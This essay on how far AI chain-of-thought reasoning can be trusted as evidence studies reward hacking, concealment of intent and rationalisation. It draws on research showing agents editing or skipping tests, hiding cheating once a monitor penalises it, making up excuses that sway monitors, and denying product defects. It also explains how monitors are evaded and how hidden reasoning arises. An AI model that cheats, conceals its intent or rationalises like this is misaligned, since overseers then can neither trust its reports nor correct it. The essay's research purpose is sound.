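Hints about a professor or a stolen answer key are unusual in exam questions, and models might treat ordinary influences differently. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, therefore looked for rationalisation without planting hints. They used 7,400 pairs of questions, in which one question asked whether X was larger than Y and the other whether Y was larger than X, and asked models each question ten times. One answer in each pair should be yes and the other no. They counted a pair as unfaithful if a model gave the same answer in at least 15 of the 20 responses and leaned towards that answer on similar questions.

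In one pair of questions, Claude 3.7 Sonnet compared the release dates of two films and answered yes nearly every time, even when the films were swapped in the question. Without a reliable release date for one film, *Puratchikkaaran*, it gave dates between 1987 and 2013 to suit the answer. In other pairs, models changed the standard instead of the facts. They measured a city's area narrowly when arguing that it was the smaller one and more widely when arguing that it was the larger.

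The first version of the paper found that 3% to 20% of pairs were unfaithful, depending on the model. A later revision reports much lower rates for reasoning models. In the first version, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was unfaithful on 16.3% of pairs without extended reasoning and 3.2% with a small allowance of it, but the rate rose again with a much larger allowance. With the larger allowance, the model often made up reasons to answer questions that it had previously declined for lack of information.

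Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that the wording of a question might instead change which facts a model recalls, and that those facts might then determine the answer. In that case, the reasoning would be inconsistent across questions but would still have produced each answer. They consider rationalisation more likely, partly because they found signs of the bias in the models' activations before the reasoning began.

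An inspector could adapt the method to the land case. She could ask the agent whether the landowner's parcel would drain more streets than the one next door, and later ask the same question with the parcels swapped. If the agent favoured the landowner's parcel both times and changed its flood figures to fit, the figures probably weren't the reason for its choice. She would not need to find any mention of the developer.

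### Training that produces excuses

Rationalisation can also develop when an agent's instructions conflict with its training. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) used reinforcement learning to teach a small model, Meta's Llama 3 8B, one kind of behaviour, then gave it a set of written principles (a "constitution") that required the opposite. For instance, they rewarded the model for recommending a payment now over a larger one later, then told it to seek the greatest long-term benefit.

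The trained model increasingly went against its principles while arguing that it was following them. To justify taking the money now, it wrote, "I may not even need it in a year". A version trained to comply with harmful requests reasoned that a racist essay would be good for society because it would anger people and raise awareness of racism. Training rewarded the model for its recommendations and not for making excuses, but the excuses appeared once the training conflicted with its principles.

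Howe and Carroll call this motivated reasoning, a term they take from the psychologist Ziva Kunda's work on people. The reasoner starts with a desired outcome, emphasises what supports it and plays down what does not. They distinguish this from unfaithfulness, because a chain of thought could accurately record every step of a biased argument. Suppose training has taught the land agent to prefer the developer's parcels, and the authority then instructs it to treat all landowners equally. The agent might reason from that instruction to the same parcel, and its trace could record the argument accurately but still mislead anyone who took the argument at face value.

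The experiment is only a rough guide to commercial agents. The model was small, and all its training rewarded the behaviour that the principles later forbade, which no serious developer would intend. The main version also asked the model for its preferred answer before it worked through the principles, which encourages it to justify that answer afterwards. When Howe and Carroll removed that request, motivated reasoning usually still increased over training, though less steadily.

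AISI has since reported motivated reasoning in a much more capable model. The institute re-examined the run in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 created fake identities to get malicious code past a volunteer. According to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, researchers gave the model a summary of its actions so far, edited to make clear that the target was a real person unconnected to the test. The model attacked as often as before. It would agree that an attack would be harmful and then go ahead, or justify the attack by wrongly concluding that the target was simulated. It never wrongly argued that a simulated target was real.

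The direction of a model's mistakes can be good evidence of motivated reasoning, because an unbiased reasoner with poor information should err in both directions. The comparison works only if the tests include both simulated and real targets, since a model that faces only real targets cannot make the opposite mistake. In the land case, an expert could compare the agent's flood estimates with the official records for many parcels. If the agent overestimated flooding on land the developer wanted but was accurate elsewhere, carelessness would be a poor explanation, even if each estimate looked reasonable in its own trace.

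### How an innocent explanation sways a monitor

Howe and Carroll also tested whether their model's excuses would persuade a monitor. The monitor, Llama 3 8B without the extra training, judged twice whether each response respected the principles, once from the final answer alone and once with the reasoning included. As the model's training progressed, the monitor approved a growing number of violations when it saw the reasoning, even though it flagged the same violations from the answer alone.

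A larger monitor, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, did much better, approving at most two violations out of 60. But developers often prefer small monitors because they are faster and cheaper. They could have the small monitor refer doubtful cases to a larger one, but that would miss violations that the small monitor doesn't flag as doubtful because it has accepted an excuse for them.

A powerful monitor may not solve the problem. Exame describes a security simulation in which AISI had OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra look for violations by GPT-6 Astra, another OpenAI model. The monitor missed 19% of the records containing a violation when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought. OpenAI's published account of the test gives neither the number of records nor a reason the monitor did worse with the chain of thought, so the result is hard to generalise.

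At OpenAI's request, AISI temporarily used only OpenAI models to process the full reasoning, and it says this made its evaluations less effective. It warns that models from the same family may have similar blind spots. A court that let a supplier choose which model read the land agent's trace would run the same risk.

Human reviewers may be open to the same influence. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* reports on an analysis by researchers at the University of Oxford and SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk. When an AI agent submits code for review, it attaches its own account of what it did and why, and the reviewer tends to go along with the stated intent. The researchers worked from public descriptions of AI companies and did not observe any reviews, so their analysis does not show how often reviewers are swayed in this way.

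These findings are in tension with the advantage that monitors usually gain from reading a model's reasoning, which OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) also describes, but both can be true. Reasoning that contains an admission helps a monitor, but an excuse can mislead it.

An inspector can't tell in advance which she will find. She could protect herself by judging the agent's actions first, recording her conclusion, and only then reading the reasoning. In the land case, that would mean comparing the chosen parcel with the rejected ones before reading why the agent chose it. The reasoning could then give her new grounds for suspicion, but a fluent argument about drainage wouldn't be enough to dispel the suspicion she already had.

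### What unfaithful reasoning can still reveal

Researchers disagree about how much these experiments count against written reasoning as evidence. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) warns that chains of thought often differ from how models decide, and objects to their use as a way to interpret models in about a quarter of the papers it surveyed. Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava reply in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) that the hint experiment is too strict because it classes any chain of thought that doesn't mention the hint as unfaithful, even if the hint shaped the steps the model wrote down. Exame reports that, for some models, other measures rated as faithful more than half of the explanations that had failed the hint experiment.

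The land agent could produce an explanation of this kind if it relied on a flood study the developer had paid for. Its chain of thought might describe, accurately and at length, how the study's figures led it to choose the parcel. An inspector who looked into the study could discover the developer's influence, even though the agent never mentioned it.

METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) argues that models need written text for long reasoning but not for a single step. A model's failure to mention a simple hint is therefore weak evidence that it could hide a complicated plan, such as one to sabotage a project.

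METR tested this with mathematics problems that the models could not solve and whose answers were hard to guess. It supplied the answers through 131 clues of varying difficulty. One clue gave the answer as a sum that required counting the characters in a Latin phrase. METR examined 21,272 runs in which the clue was too complex for the model to use without written reasoning. Only three were plausible cases of the model neither showing its working nor mentioning that it was using a clue.

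By this relaxed standard, a chain of thought is faithful if it either shows all the main steps or acknowledges the clue. METR gives the example of a model that receives the clue "7 + 8 × 2", writes that a dream told it to multiply 8 by 2, and later adds 7 to answer 23. This chain of thought passes because it shows the whole calculation, although the model lied about where the calculation came from. Under a strict standard, which requires the model to acknowledge the clue, METR found that models were not reliably faithful even when the clues were complex.

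The relaxed standard suits a developer who wants to know what a model is doing. It is less suitable for detecting pretext, because the source of an idea may be what the agent has misreported. A trace could show every step the land agent took to build its case for the parcel and still give a false reason for starting with that parcel.

METR also built a detector that was given the problem and the reasoning but not the clue. It identified 99.3% of the runs in which a model had used a clue, and wrongly flagged about 4% of those in which a model had solved the problem honestly. It did almost as well on simple clues that the models often failed to mention. But METR had chosen problems beyond the models' abilities, so a correct answer would usually have appeared without a sound derivation. If the parcel does drain well, the land agent can give a sound argument for drainage, and a detector would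 then have no gap in the reasoning to find.

Other experiments support METR's distinction between simple and complex influences. *AI safety at the frontier: paper highlights, July 25*, a research digest, describes one in which models were unfaithful in 14–19% of cases with simple hints and in none with complex ones. The improvement was smaller in the 2026 tests of newer models. In *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, requiring models to trace several steps to act on a nudge raised the share of behaviour changes the monitor caught from 12% to 51% in the setting where detection had been lowest.

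The landowner is therefore more likely to find written evidence of a hidden purpose if that purpose was complicated. A slight preference for the developer's land might leave no written sign, but a plan to assemble the developer's whole site over several years, spacing out the purchases so that nobody noticed, would take so much working out that the agent would probably have to write some of it down.

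Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, judges that current systems are still relatively bad at concealing misconduct, because recent incidents left plenty of evidence in reasoning traces and logs. That judgement rests on discovered incidents, which would not include well-concealed ones. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report from AISI's own testing that many properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

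### How people explain their own choices

People would often fail the hint experiment too. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described a study in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None of them mentioned position when explaining their choice, and almost all denied its influence when asked. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their behaviour by working out what would plausibly have caused it, much as an outside observer would.

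A manager who sincerely believes he dismissed someone for lateness may be mistaken about his reasons, just as an AI agent's trace may omit something that influenced its decision. Courts regularly hear testimony like the manager's. It would be unfair to reject the agent's trace merely because it omits an influence when a court would accept an equally incomplete account from an official. But a judge who would question an official's account of his motives should be just as willing to question the agent's, even though the trace looks more like a technical record than testimony.

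An AI agent is also easier to check than a person, because an inspector with access to the model can re-run its decision with the facts changed. Nobody could have re-run the decision to dismiss Melvin Hicks to see whether a white supervisor in the same position would also have been dismissed.

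## Training against a monitor and the hiding of intent

Most of these experiments used models that had not been trained to hide what influenced them, but a supplier could accidentally train a model to do this. If a monitor keeps finding incriminating remarks in the land agent's reasoning, an obvious remedy is to reduce the agent's reward whenever the monitor flags one. The agent may then stop writing about the developer but keep favouring the developer's land.

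Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI tried this remedy on coding agents in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). They first measured how well a monitor could detect cheating from an agent's reasoning. They then made a monitor's verdict part of the reward and tracked both the cheating and its detection. The agent that wrote "Let's hack" comes from the first part.

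### Detection before anyone trained against the monitor

That agent belonged to the same family as OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini models and was more capable than either. One of its two widespread exploits ended the program before all the tests had run, and the other made the testing software skip them. Both left recognisable phrases in the code, so the researchers could find them with a text search and use the results as an answer key.

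Two monitors, both GPT-4o with the same prompt, checked for cheating while the agent trained. One saw only the agent's actions and final output, while the other also saw the agent's chain of thought. The table gives each monitor's recall, the share of actual cheating it flagged.

| Exploit | Recall from actions only | Recall from reasoning and actions |
|---|---|---|
| Ending the program early | 40% | 93% |
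| Skipping the tests | 80% | 97% |
| Both together | 60% | 95% |

The monitor that read the reasoning achieved its better recall without flagging everything. About 77% of its alarms matched one of the two exploits, compared with 81% for the other monitor. These figures are rough and probably too low, because both monitors checked for any kind of cheating and an alarm about a third exploit counts here as an error.

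The monitor also caught cheats that each worked on only one task. In some, the agent wrote placeholder code because the tests were too weak to detect it, and in others it copied the expected answers from the test files. The researchers found the first of the two widespread exploits at about the same time as the monitor, but the monitor detected the second before they did.

The 95% figure applies only to two crude exploits that a text search can find. Both the monitor and the researchers may have missed subtler cheating. Baker and colleagues say they found few cheats that the monitor had missed, but they call this evidence anecdotal and want a more systematic study.

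Even so, the gap between the monitors is striking because the cheating was visible in the code. The land agent's actions would reveal less to a monitor, since recommending a riverside parcel for drainage looks innocent whatever the reason. An inspector would therefore depend more on the agent's reasoning, and would lose more if training changed what the agent wrote.

### What happened when objections cost the agent its reward

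For the second part, the researchers used a less capable model and similar coding tasks. They deliberately made it possible for the agent to edit the tests, but instructed it not to. This let them measure cheating without relying on the monitor. They counted a program as a cheat if it passed all the tests as the agent left them but failed at least one of the original tests. This measure misses other forms of cheating, but editing the tests was the easiest exploit for the agent to learn.

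They first trained an agent in the ordinary way, with a reward for passing all the tests. It cheated more as training went on. By the middle of training, a GPT-4o monitor that read only the agent's chain of thought was catching nearly all of this cheating, because the agent wrote openly about what it was going to do.

The researchers then trained a second agent with one change: to earn the reward, it had to pass all the tests without setting off the monitor. This agent wrote more correct programs than the first and cheated less overall. But it still cheated at a fairly high rate, and the monitor's recall fell almost to zero. The agent's reasoning before a cheat now looked like ordinary work on the problem. Baker and colleagues call this obfuscated reward hacking.

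The monitor's alarms had therefore fallen much more than the cheating had. Anyone who saw only the alarms would have concluded that the second agent was honest, and might have released it instead of the first, whose misconduct was at least easy to find.

The harm depended on how much training the agent had received. Early on, the penalty produced more correct programs than ordinary training, with no more cheating. To find when this changed, Baker and colleagues had both agents retry each task until the monitor accepted an attempt, up to a limit of 32. From about a quarter of the way through training, the share of accepted attempts that were cheats rose quickly for the agent trained with the penalty but stayed low for the other agent.

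Filtering out suspicious work, instead of penalizing it, avoids teaching the agent what the monitor flags, but it can take many attempts. Midway through training, the ordinary agent cheated so often and so openly that it frequently used up all 32 attempts without producing anything the monitor would accept.

An AI developer could also apply the penalty briefly and stop before the model learns to hide its intent. Knowing when to stop requires a measure of misconduct that doesn't depend on the monitor, and the researchers had one only because they designed their tasks to provide it. The land agent's supplier might partly measure misconduct by comparing each recommendation with flood records. But if the property developer's parcels mostly drain well, the comparison would show little, and the supplier could not tell when to stop.

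The experiment may make concealment look easier than it is. Editing a test is simple, and the agent could do it undetected only because the monitor could not see its actions. A more complicated cheat might require planning that the agent has to write down. Baker and colleagues accept this, but they expect more capable models to be able to do more without legible reasoning.

### Why hidden cheating pays as well as honest work

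A simple formula shows how the penalty can produce this result. Let the agent's reward be

R = T − λM

where T is the reward for the task, M is 1 if the monitor objects and 0 if it does not, and λ is the size of the penalty. Suppose that passing the tests earns 10 points and an objection costs 10. An objection then cancels the whole reward for a program that passes, as it did in the experiment.

| What the agent does | T | λM | R |
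|---|---|---|---|
| Writes a correct program | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Cheats, and the reasoning shows it | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Cheats, and the reasoning does not show it | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Tries honestly and fails the tests | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Correct work and hidden cheating receive the same reward because the formula has no term for cheating itself. It combines a task reward, which a model can get by cheating, with a penalty that depends on what the monitor reads.

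Whether the agent learns to work honestly or to cheat depends partly on how often each approach succeeds. Suppose a pass earns 10 points and the agent loses 10 if the monitor catches it cheating. On hard tasks, where honest attempts pass 20% of the time, honesty averages 2 points. If cheating passes 95% of the time and the monitor catches 30% of cheats, cheating averages 9.5 − 3 = 6.5 points. Training will favour cheating on these tasks unless the monitor catches at least 75% of cheats. On easier tasks, where honest attempts pass 90% of the time and average 9 points, training favours honesty even if the monitor catches only 30%.

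Whether an agent learns to hide its intent also depends on what it already does. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only behaviour that occurs during training, so it can't reinforce cheating without writing about it if the agent never does this. If the agent does it once in a thousand attempts, that may be enough for a long training run to reinforce.

The monitor's recall doesn't stay fixed either. The 30% in the example is an average over cheats that the monitor always detects and cheats that it never detects. The first kind earns −0.5 (9.5 − 10), and the second earns 9.5. Training makes the second kind more common, so the monitor catches a shrinking share of the cheating even though the monitor itself hasn't changed. A monitor that starts with 95% recall could end up near zero in the same way.

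A heavier penalty is only a partial fix. If the agent loses 100 points for each objection, honest work on the hard tasks scores higher on average than cheating as long as the monitor catches more than 7.5% of cheats. But the heavier penalty also widens the gap in score between cheats that show in the reasoning and cheats that do not, which strengthens the incentive to conceal. Once the agent has found a way of cheating that the monitor catches less than 7.5% of the time, cheating again scores higher.

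This can happen without the agent wanting to deceive anyone. In some attempts the reasoning happens to leave out the plan, and training makes such attempts more likely. The resulting agent might still form a plan and withhold it, or it might edit tests out of habit, with no plan to withhold. Only the first case resembles a person giving a pretext. The monitor could have almost no recall in either case, so low recall would not distinguish between them.

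The land agent's score makes the problem worse because it gives no points for a good drainage site that the developer doesn't want. Suppose the developer's parcel is the best site in one case out of ten, and the agent earns 10 points each time it picks that parcel. An agent that always picks the best site averages 1 point, while one that always picks the developer's parcel and never mentions the favouritism averages 10. If the supplier adds a penalty for reasoning that reveals favouritism, training will mostly teach the agent to leave it out of its reasoning. The supplier would do better to stop giving points for choosing the developer's land.

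### Pressure that nobody intended

A developer can push a model towards concealment without including a monitor in the reward. In the OpenAI work, when the first monitor flagged a cheat, Baker and colleagues repaired the task that had allowed it. These repairs removed only the exploits that the monitor detected, so the agent could still earn reward from any it missed. They found no evidence that this had done harm and expected the effect to be very small. They see a similar risk in showing users summaries of the reasoning before asking which of two answers they prefer, because the users' choices then reward reasoning that makes a pleasant summary.

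Training that judges only the final output may also change the reasoning. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Hadida and colleagues in which concealment learned from such training carried over to tasks the model had not seen. In the land case, reviewers who reject every recommendation that mentions the developer might therefore affect what the agent writes in its private reasoning, even though they never read it.

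A model may even learn to disguise its reasoning from reading about monitors. Haskins and colleagues trained OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B on two sets of invented documents. The first taught it to conceal product defects from customers. The second described a monitor that read the model's reasoning and threatened to shut the model down if it detected concealment. The documents contained no examples of disguised reasoning, and nothing in the training rewarded it. When Anwar and colleagues repeated the experiment, the model denied the defect in 55.6% of the cases where one existed, and a monitor reading its reasoning caught only 39.5% of those denials.

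Training a model to write less, which saves money, can have a milder effect. Anwar and colleagues trained the same open-weight model to reach correct answers with less text, and had another AI model grade its reasoning from 0 to 4 for legibility and coverage. On a set of difficult science questions, the average grade fell from 3.79 to 3.48 over 200 steps of training. The drop is small, but the grade concerns only the steps that lead to an answer. A land agent can make a drainage argument without remarking that the parcel happens to suit the developer, so that remark might be among the first things to disappear from its reasoning under pressure to be brief.

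### Graders that saw the reasoning by accident

AI companies have also trained against reasoning by mistake. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error at Anthropic exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the system that calculated the reward. The error affected the models Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and went unnoticed for a long time. An earlier error had also exposed chains of thought in a much smaller number of runs late in the training of Opus 4.6.

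OpenAI disclosed a similar mistake in May 2026. In some of its training, the AI models that graded an agent's work could also read the agent's reasoning. The company discovered this after it built a system to detect such exposure automatically and ran it on past training. It concluded that the damage was probably slight. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, received a draft of the findings from OpenAI and published its own assessment, *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*.

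OpenAI's main evidence was that graders that saw the reasoning gave much the same scores as graders that did not, and that the models' scores on a test of monitorability stayed fairly constant through the affected training. The reviewer thought this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the disclosure would otherwise have caused.

The remaining concern is that the training suppressed rare remarks. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the training runs. Redwood Research imagines that the model mentioned a goal of gaining power in one in a thousand of those runs, and that the grader penalized it only in those cases. The model might then learn to stop mentioning the goal while the rest of its reasoning stayed the same. The monitorability score would not change, and the comparison of graders was too coarse to detect such a small difference. The reviewer put the chance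 that the training had suppressed such remarks at perhaps 3%.

OpenAI also ran experiments in which larger numbers of graded samples did not change various properties of the reasoning. According to the review, these experiments are persuasive for the properties OpenAI tested, such as how confident the reasoning sounded. But much less pressure may be enough to change a model's willingness to mention a bad motive. It is hard to calculate how much pressure would be too much, partly because companies treat the scale of their training as a trade secret.

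The remarks a landowner would look for are the kind this evidence covers least well. Redwood Research adds that the case for reassurance is reasonable for readers who trust OpenAI, but "absolutely not convincing" for anyone who assumes the company chose what to report. Someone suing the supplier would probably assume this, and her expert would need the training records that OpenAI did not publish.

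Developers often train new models on text from older ones, so a habit of concealment could also pass from one model to the next. Redwood Research thinks that such inheritance, or the influence of output training, could easily matter more than a small amount of accidental grading.

OpenAI has become more pessimistic about monitorability. In 2025, it reported that reinforcement learning at the scale it then used did not appear to reduce monitorability meaningfully. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can both increase controllability, a model's ability to shape its reasoning when instructed to. OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more capable, though it calls its measures imperfect proxies.

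### An attempt to undo the damage

If training can make reasoning less informative, other training might make it informative again. Earlier researchers rewarded the model when a monitor judged its behaviour correctly, but got limited and inconsistent gains. Anwar and colleagues instead reward reasoning that helps predict what the model does next, without using a monitor.

Call the prompt X, the chain of thought Z and the output O. Their method tries to increase the conditional mutual information

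I(O; Z | X)

which measures how much the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the output for someone who already knows the prompt. If it is zero, the reasoning gives that person no help in predicting what the model will do.

To estimate it, they have the model answer each prompt n times, which produces n pairs of reasoning and output. The reward for pair i is

r_i = (1/|o_i|) · [ log π(o_i | x, z_i) − log( (1/n) · Σ_k π(o_i | x, z_k) ) ]

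Here π(o | x, z) is the probability that the model gives output o after prompt x and reasoning z, and |o_i| is the length of the output in tokens. The first term inside the brackets measures how likely the output was after its own reasoning, and the second measures how likely it was on average across all n pieces of reasoning for the same prompt.

Suppose the land agent considers the same case four times and recommends parcel A on one of those occasions. If that recommendation has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.2 after each of the other three pieces of reasoning, the average is 0.35. Ignoring length, the reward is log(0.8/0.35), or about 0.83. If the agent's reasoning had been so vague that parcel A had a probability of 0.5 after all four pieces, the reward would be log(0.5/0.5) = 0.

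The method also caps the reward for the most informative reasoning, so that training concentrates on the least informative. It limits how far the model may change the outputs that follow a given piece of reasoning, as measured by the χ² divergence. Without that limit, the model could raise its mutual information by giving ordinary words private meanings that predict its output without informing a human reader.

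For the main test, Anwar and colleagues took a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and trained it to pass visible programming tests while avoiding a monitor's objections. They picked a version that often cheated and hid the cheating. Hidden tests showed which programs worked. The table compares that version with two repaired ones. A false alarm is an objection to a program that was not a cheat.

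| Model | Programs that cheat | Programs that work | Monitor's recall on cheats | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concealing model | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Repaired without the χ² limit | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| Repaired with the χ² limit | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |

The middle row is the worse fix, even though it has the least cheating and the highest recall. Only about a fifth of its programs worked, and the results varied widely between training runs. Most of its alarms would also be false. Out of 100 programs, the monitor would flag roughly 6 cheats and 18 programs that were not cheats. With the χ² limit, it would flag about 10 cheats and 3 other programs, though it would still miss about 17 cheats.

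The method also partly reversed the other kinds of damage. It recovered 56.3% of the monitorability lost on the science questions under pressure for brevity, while keeping 80.2% of the reduction in text length. The model trained on invented documents denied defects in 24.5% of cases instead of 55.6%, and the monitor caught 93.1% of the remaining denials.

Anwar and colleagues distinguish two ways such training can work. Under revelation, the model behaves as before, but its reasoning exposes what it is doing. Under replacement, both its reasoning and its behavior change. In the coding test, most of the gain in working programs came from replacement. That is good for a developer, who wants an honest model, but less useful to someone investigating a past decision. A retrained land agent might write candidly about drainage and recommend another parcel without revealing why the original agent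 chose her parcel.

The objective can also miss pretext, because it rewards reasoning that predicts the output whether or not that reasoning states the agent's actual reason. A detailed argument that parcel A drains best makes a recommendation of parcel A very likely, so it earns a high reward even if the agent chose the parcel to benefit the developer. The method would therefore discourage vague reasoning more reliably than it would discourage a specific, well-argued excuse.

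The evidence comes from models that researchers deliberately damaged, and the model in the coding test has only about seven billion weights. Anwar and colleagues say others still need to test the method on failures that arise naturally in stronger agents, with different monitors, and under renewed pressure to evade them. If a supplier again trained a repaired model against a monitor, the model might relearn its old behavior.

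### Keeping graders away from the reasoning

The simplest precaution is to leave the reasoning out of the reward. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, guidelines on the safety documentation it thinks developers should have before continuing any large reinforcement learning run. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, OpenAI says automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning. It also recommends that graders penalise models for exploiting their tests, and that developers store transcripts so that nobody can alter them.

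Together, these recommendations let an AI developer punish misconduct in the agent's actions while keeping its reasoning as an independent check. A supplier following them could penalise the land agent for choosing a site that the flood records don't support, but not for writing in its reasoning that the developer would be pleased.

The policy conflicts with an older view among some AI safety researchers that developers should supervise each step of a model's reasoning, because a model rewarded only for results can reach the right answer by bad reasoning. The research group Ought called this approach "safety by construction". Baker and colleagues accept that it has had successes, but point out that including a monitor's judgment in the reward is also a way of supervising the steps, and in their experiment it made the reasoning less informative. They leave open the possibility of supervising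 only part of the chain of thought.

A developer that adopts a policy of not training against a monitor gives up the real improvement that a light penalty produced, and may have to release a slightly weaker model or pay more to run it. This sacrifice has been called a "monitorability tax". In 2025, OpenAI described one version of the trade-off, in which a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one and is easier to monitor, but uses more computing power. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that its safety requirements as a whole slow its releases, but doesn't say how much of the delay comes from protecting the reasoning. Suppliers that ignore the policy avoid these disadvantages, so competition could make it hard to keep.

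Not penalizing an agent's reasoning still looks worthwhile when that reasoning may be needed as evidence. A light penalty can improve the agent's conduct, but the supplier will seldom know when to stop, and the reasoning is hard to trust once it has been penalized too much. This policy cannot guarantee candid reasoning, since indirect pressure remains. It also does not clearly rule out repairs like the one Anwar and colleagues tested, which changes the reasoning directly but calculates the reward from probabilities, without a grader judging the text.

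A promise to follow the policy would not be enough for a court, because Anthropic and OpenAI both exposed reasoning to graders without realising it. The landowner's expert should ask for the code that calculated the reward and a record of what each grader could see. OpenAI's scan of its past training suggests that a supplier with good records could answer such a request years later.

### Discrimination and coached records

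In the OpenAI experiment, the second agent cheated less than the first, so the penalty changed its conduct as well as its reasoning. The experiment therefore doesn't show that training an AI system not to discriminate only teaches it to hide discrimination. What a system learns from training also depends on what the reward measures.

If the developer of a system that ranks job applicants penalises reasoning that mentions race, the system can avoid the penalty by no longer mentioning race, even if race still affects its rankings. The developer could instead submit each application twice, with details that suggest a different race the second time, and penalise any difference in rank. Leaving race out of the reasoning would not reduce this penalty. The penalty applies the but-for test directly, and the easiest way to avoid it may be to treat the two applications alike. The system could still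 discriminate in ways that the paired applications don't cover, such as by giving weight to an applicant's neighbourhood, but it would have no particular incentive to hide this in its reasoning.

Employers face a similar choice when lawyers review their paperwork. Suppose a company's lawyers read every dismissal memo and return any that mentions the employee's age. Some managers will learn to think about performance because they now have to find examples of it. Others will keep dismissing older staff and learn which words to leave out. The lawyers will see better memos from both groups, but they could begin to tell them apart by also comparing the ages of those dismissed with the ages of those kept on despite similar faults.

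The two cases differ in what evidence remains after the coaching. A manager who has learned to write careful memos still remembers why he dismissed someone, and a court can question him under oath. His colleagues may also remember what he said before the lawyers got involved. The legal advice is usually privileged, though, so the other side may never find out what the lawyers told him to omit.

An AI agent's instructions are easier to find than a human colleague's, but its past reasoning is harder to recover. The reward is written down in code, and a court may well be able to order the supplier to produce it. But training changes the agent, and the trained agent may have no record of how it used to reason. An expert might find evidence in its activations, though suppliers can also train against monitors that read those. The closest equivalent to a colleague's recollection would be a copy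 of the agent saved before the supplier penalised its reasoning. If the supplier kept one, the expert could run it on the landowner's parcel and read what it wrote. The copy would be useful only if the agent had already learned to favour the developer when it was saved.

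## Models that can leave their reasons unwritten

An agent's chain of thought may leave out the reason that mattered even if its supplier has never penalised its reasoning. Two abilities make this possible. One is controllability, which lets a model shape its written reasoning, for example by avoiding a certain word when told to. The other is unwritten reasoning, where the model solves a problem inside the network without writing out the steps.

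These abilities would affect the land case differently. If someone told a controllable agent to keep the developer out of its reasoning, it could obey and still give weight to the developer's wishes. An agent good at unwritten reasoning would not need that instruction. It could choose the developer's parcel before writing anything and then write only about drainage. The landowner would read much the same text in both cases, but only the instructed agent would be hiding something.

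### How researchers measure each ability

Researchers measure controllability by giving a model an ordinary problem and an instruction about how its reasoning should look, then counting how often the model follows it. CoT-Control, a public test suite from OpenAI and several universities, has more than 13,000 such tasks. Each takes a problem from an established test of knowledge, science or programming and adds one instruction, such as to reason only in lower-case letters or to avoid certain words connected with the problem. These harmless, easily checked instructions are a proxy for whether a model with a bad motive could keep that motive out of its reasoning, which researchers cannot easily test.

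To measure unwritten reasoning, researchers give a model problems of varying difficulty and make it answer at once, with no chain of thought. They estimate how long a skilled person would need for each problem, then find the model's unwritten time horizon, which is the length at which it succeeds half the time. A model with a horizon of ten minutes solves about half of the problems that take a skilled person ten minutes. The horizon measures the difficulty of the problems, not how long the model spends on them.

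### The reassuring results of March 2026

OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* presented the first CoT-Control results in March 2026. The 13 models tested included GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek R1, according to Business Standard's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests*. Scores ranged from 0.1% to 15.4%, so even the most controllable model failed to follow instructions most of the time. Models often wrote in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction but kept breaking it, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the low scores.

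Longer reasoning made control harder, as did reinforcement learning. The score of OLMo-3-7B, a small open-weight model, fell by more than a factor of ten during reinforcement learning on mathematics. Larger models did somewhat better than smaller ones, but the advantage levelled off. Telling a model that someone was monitoring it raised its score slightly. An automated search for more effective prompts also raised scores, but most of the gain disappeared on new kinds of instruction.

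At the time, this looked like good news for relying on written reasoning. If more reinforcement learning and longer reasoning both reduced models' control over their written reasoning, then the training that made models more capable might also keep that reasoning candid. OpenAI concluded that controllability was "unlikely to currently pose a major risk" to monitoring, but acknowledged that it did not know why the scores were low or whether they would stay low. It promised to publish the scores for future models as an early warning.

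### GPT-6 Astra's control over its reasoning

The scores had risen sharply by September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares the model with two predecessors on CoT-Control's question-answering tasks. Because long reasoning is harder to control, the comparison uses chains of thought of similar length. With chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instruction in 60.9% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and GPT-5.5 Thinking in 1.7%. The March scores were not controlled for length, so the 15.4% reported then is not directly comparable with Astra's 60.9%.

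In one example, the tester told each model to think about anything except the question. Astra described sunlight crossing a wooden desk and then answered correctly. The question was about a historical fact, which a model can recall without working anything out, so the description did not visibly contribute to the answer.

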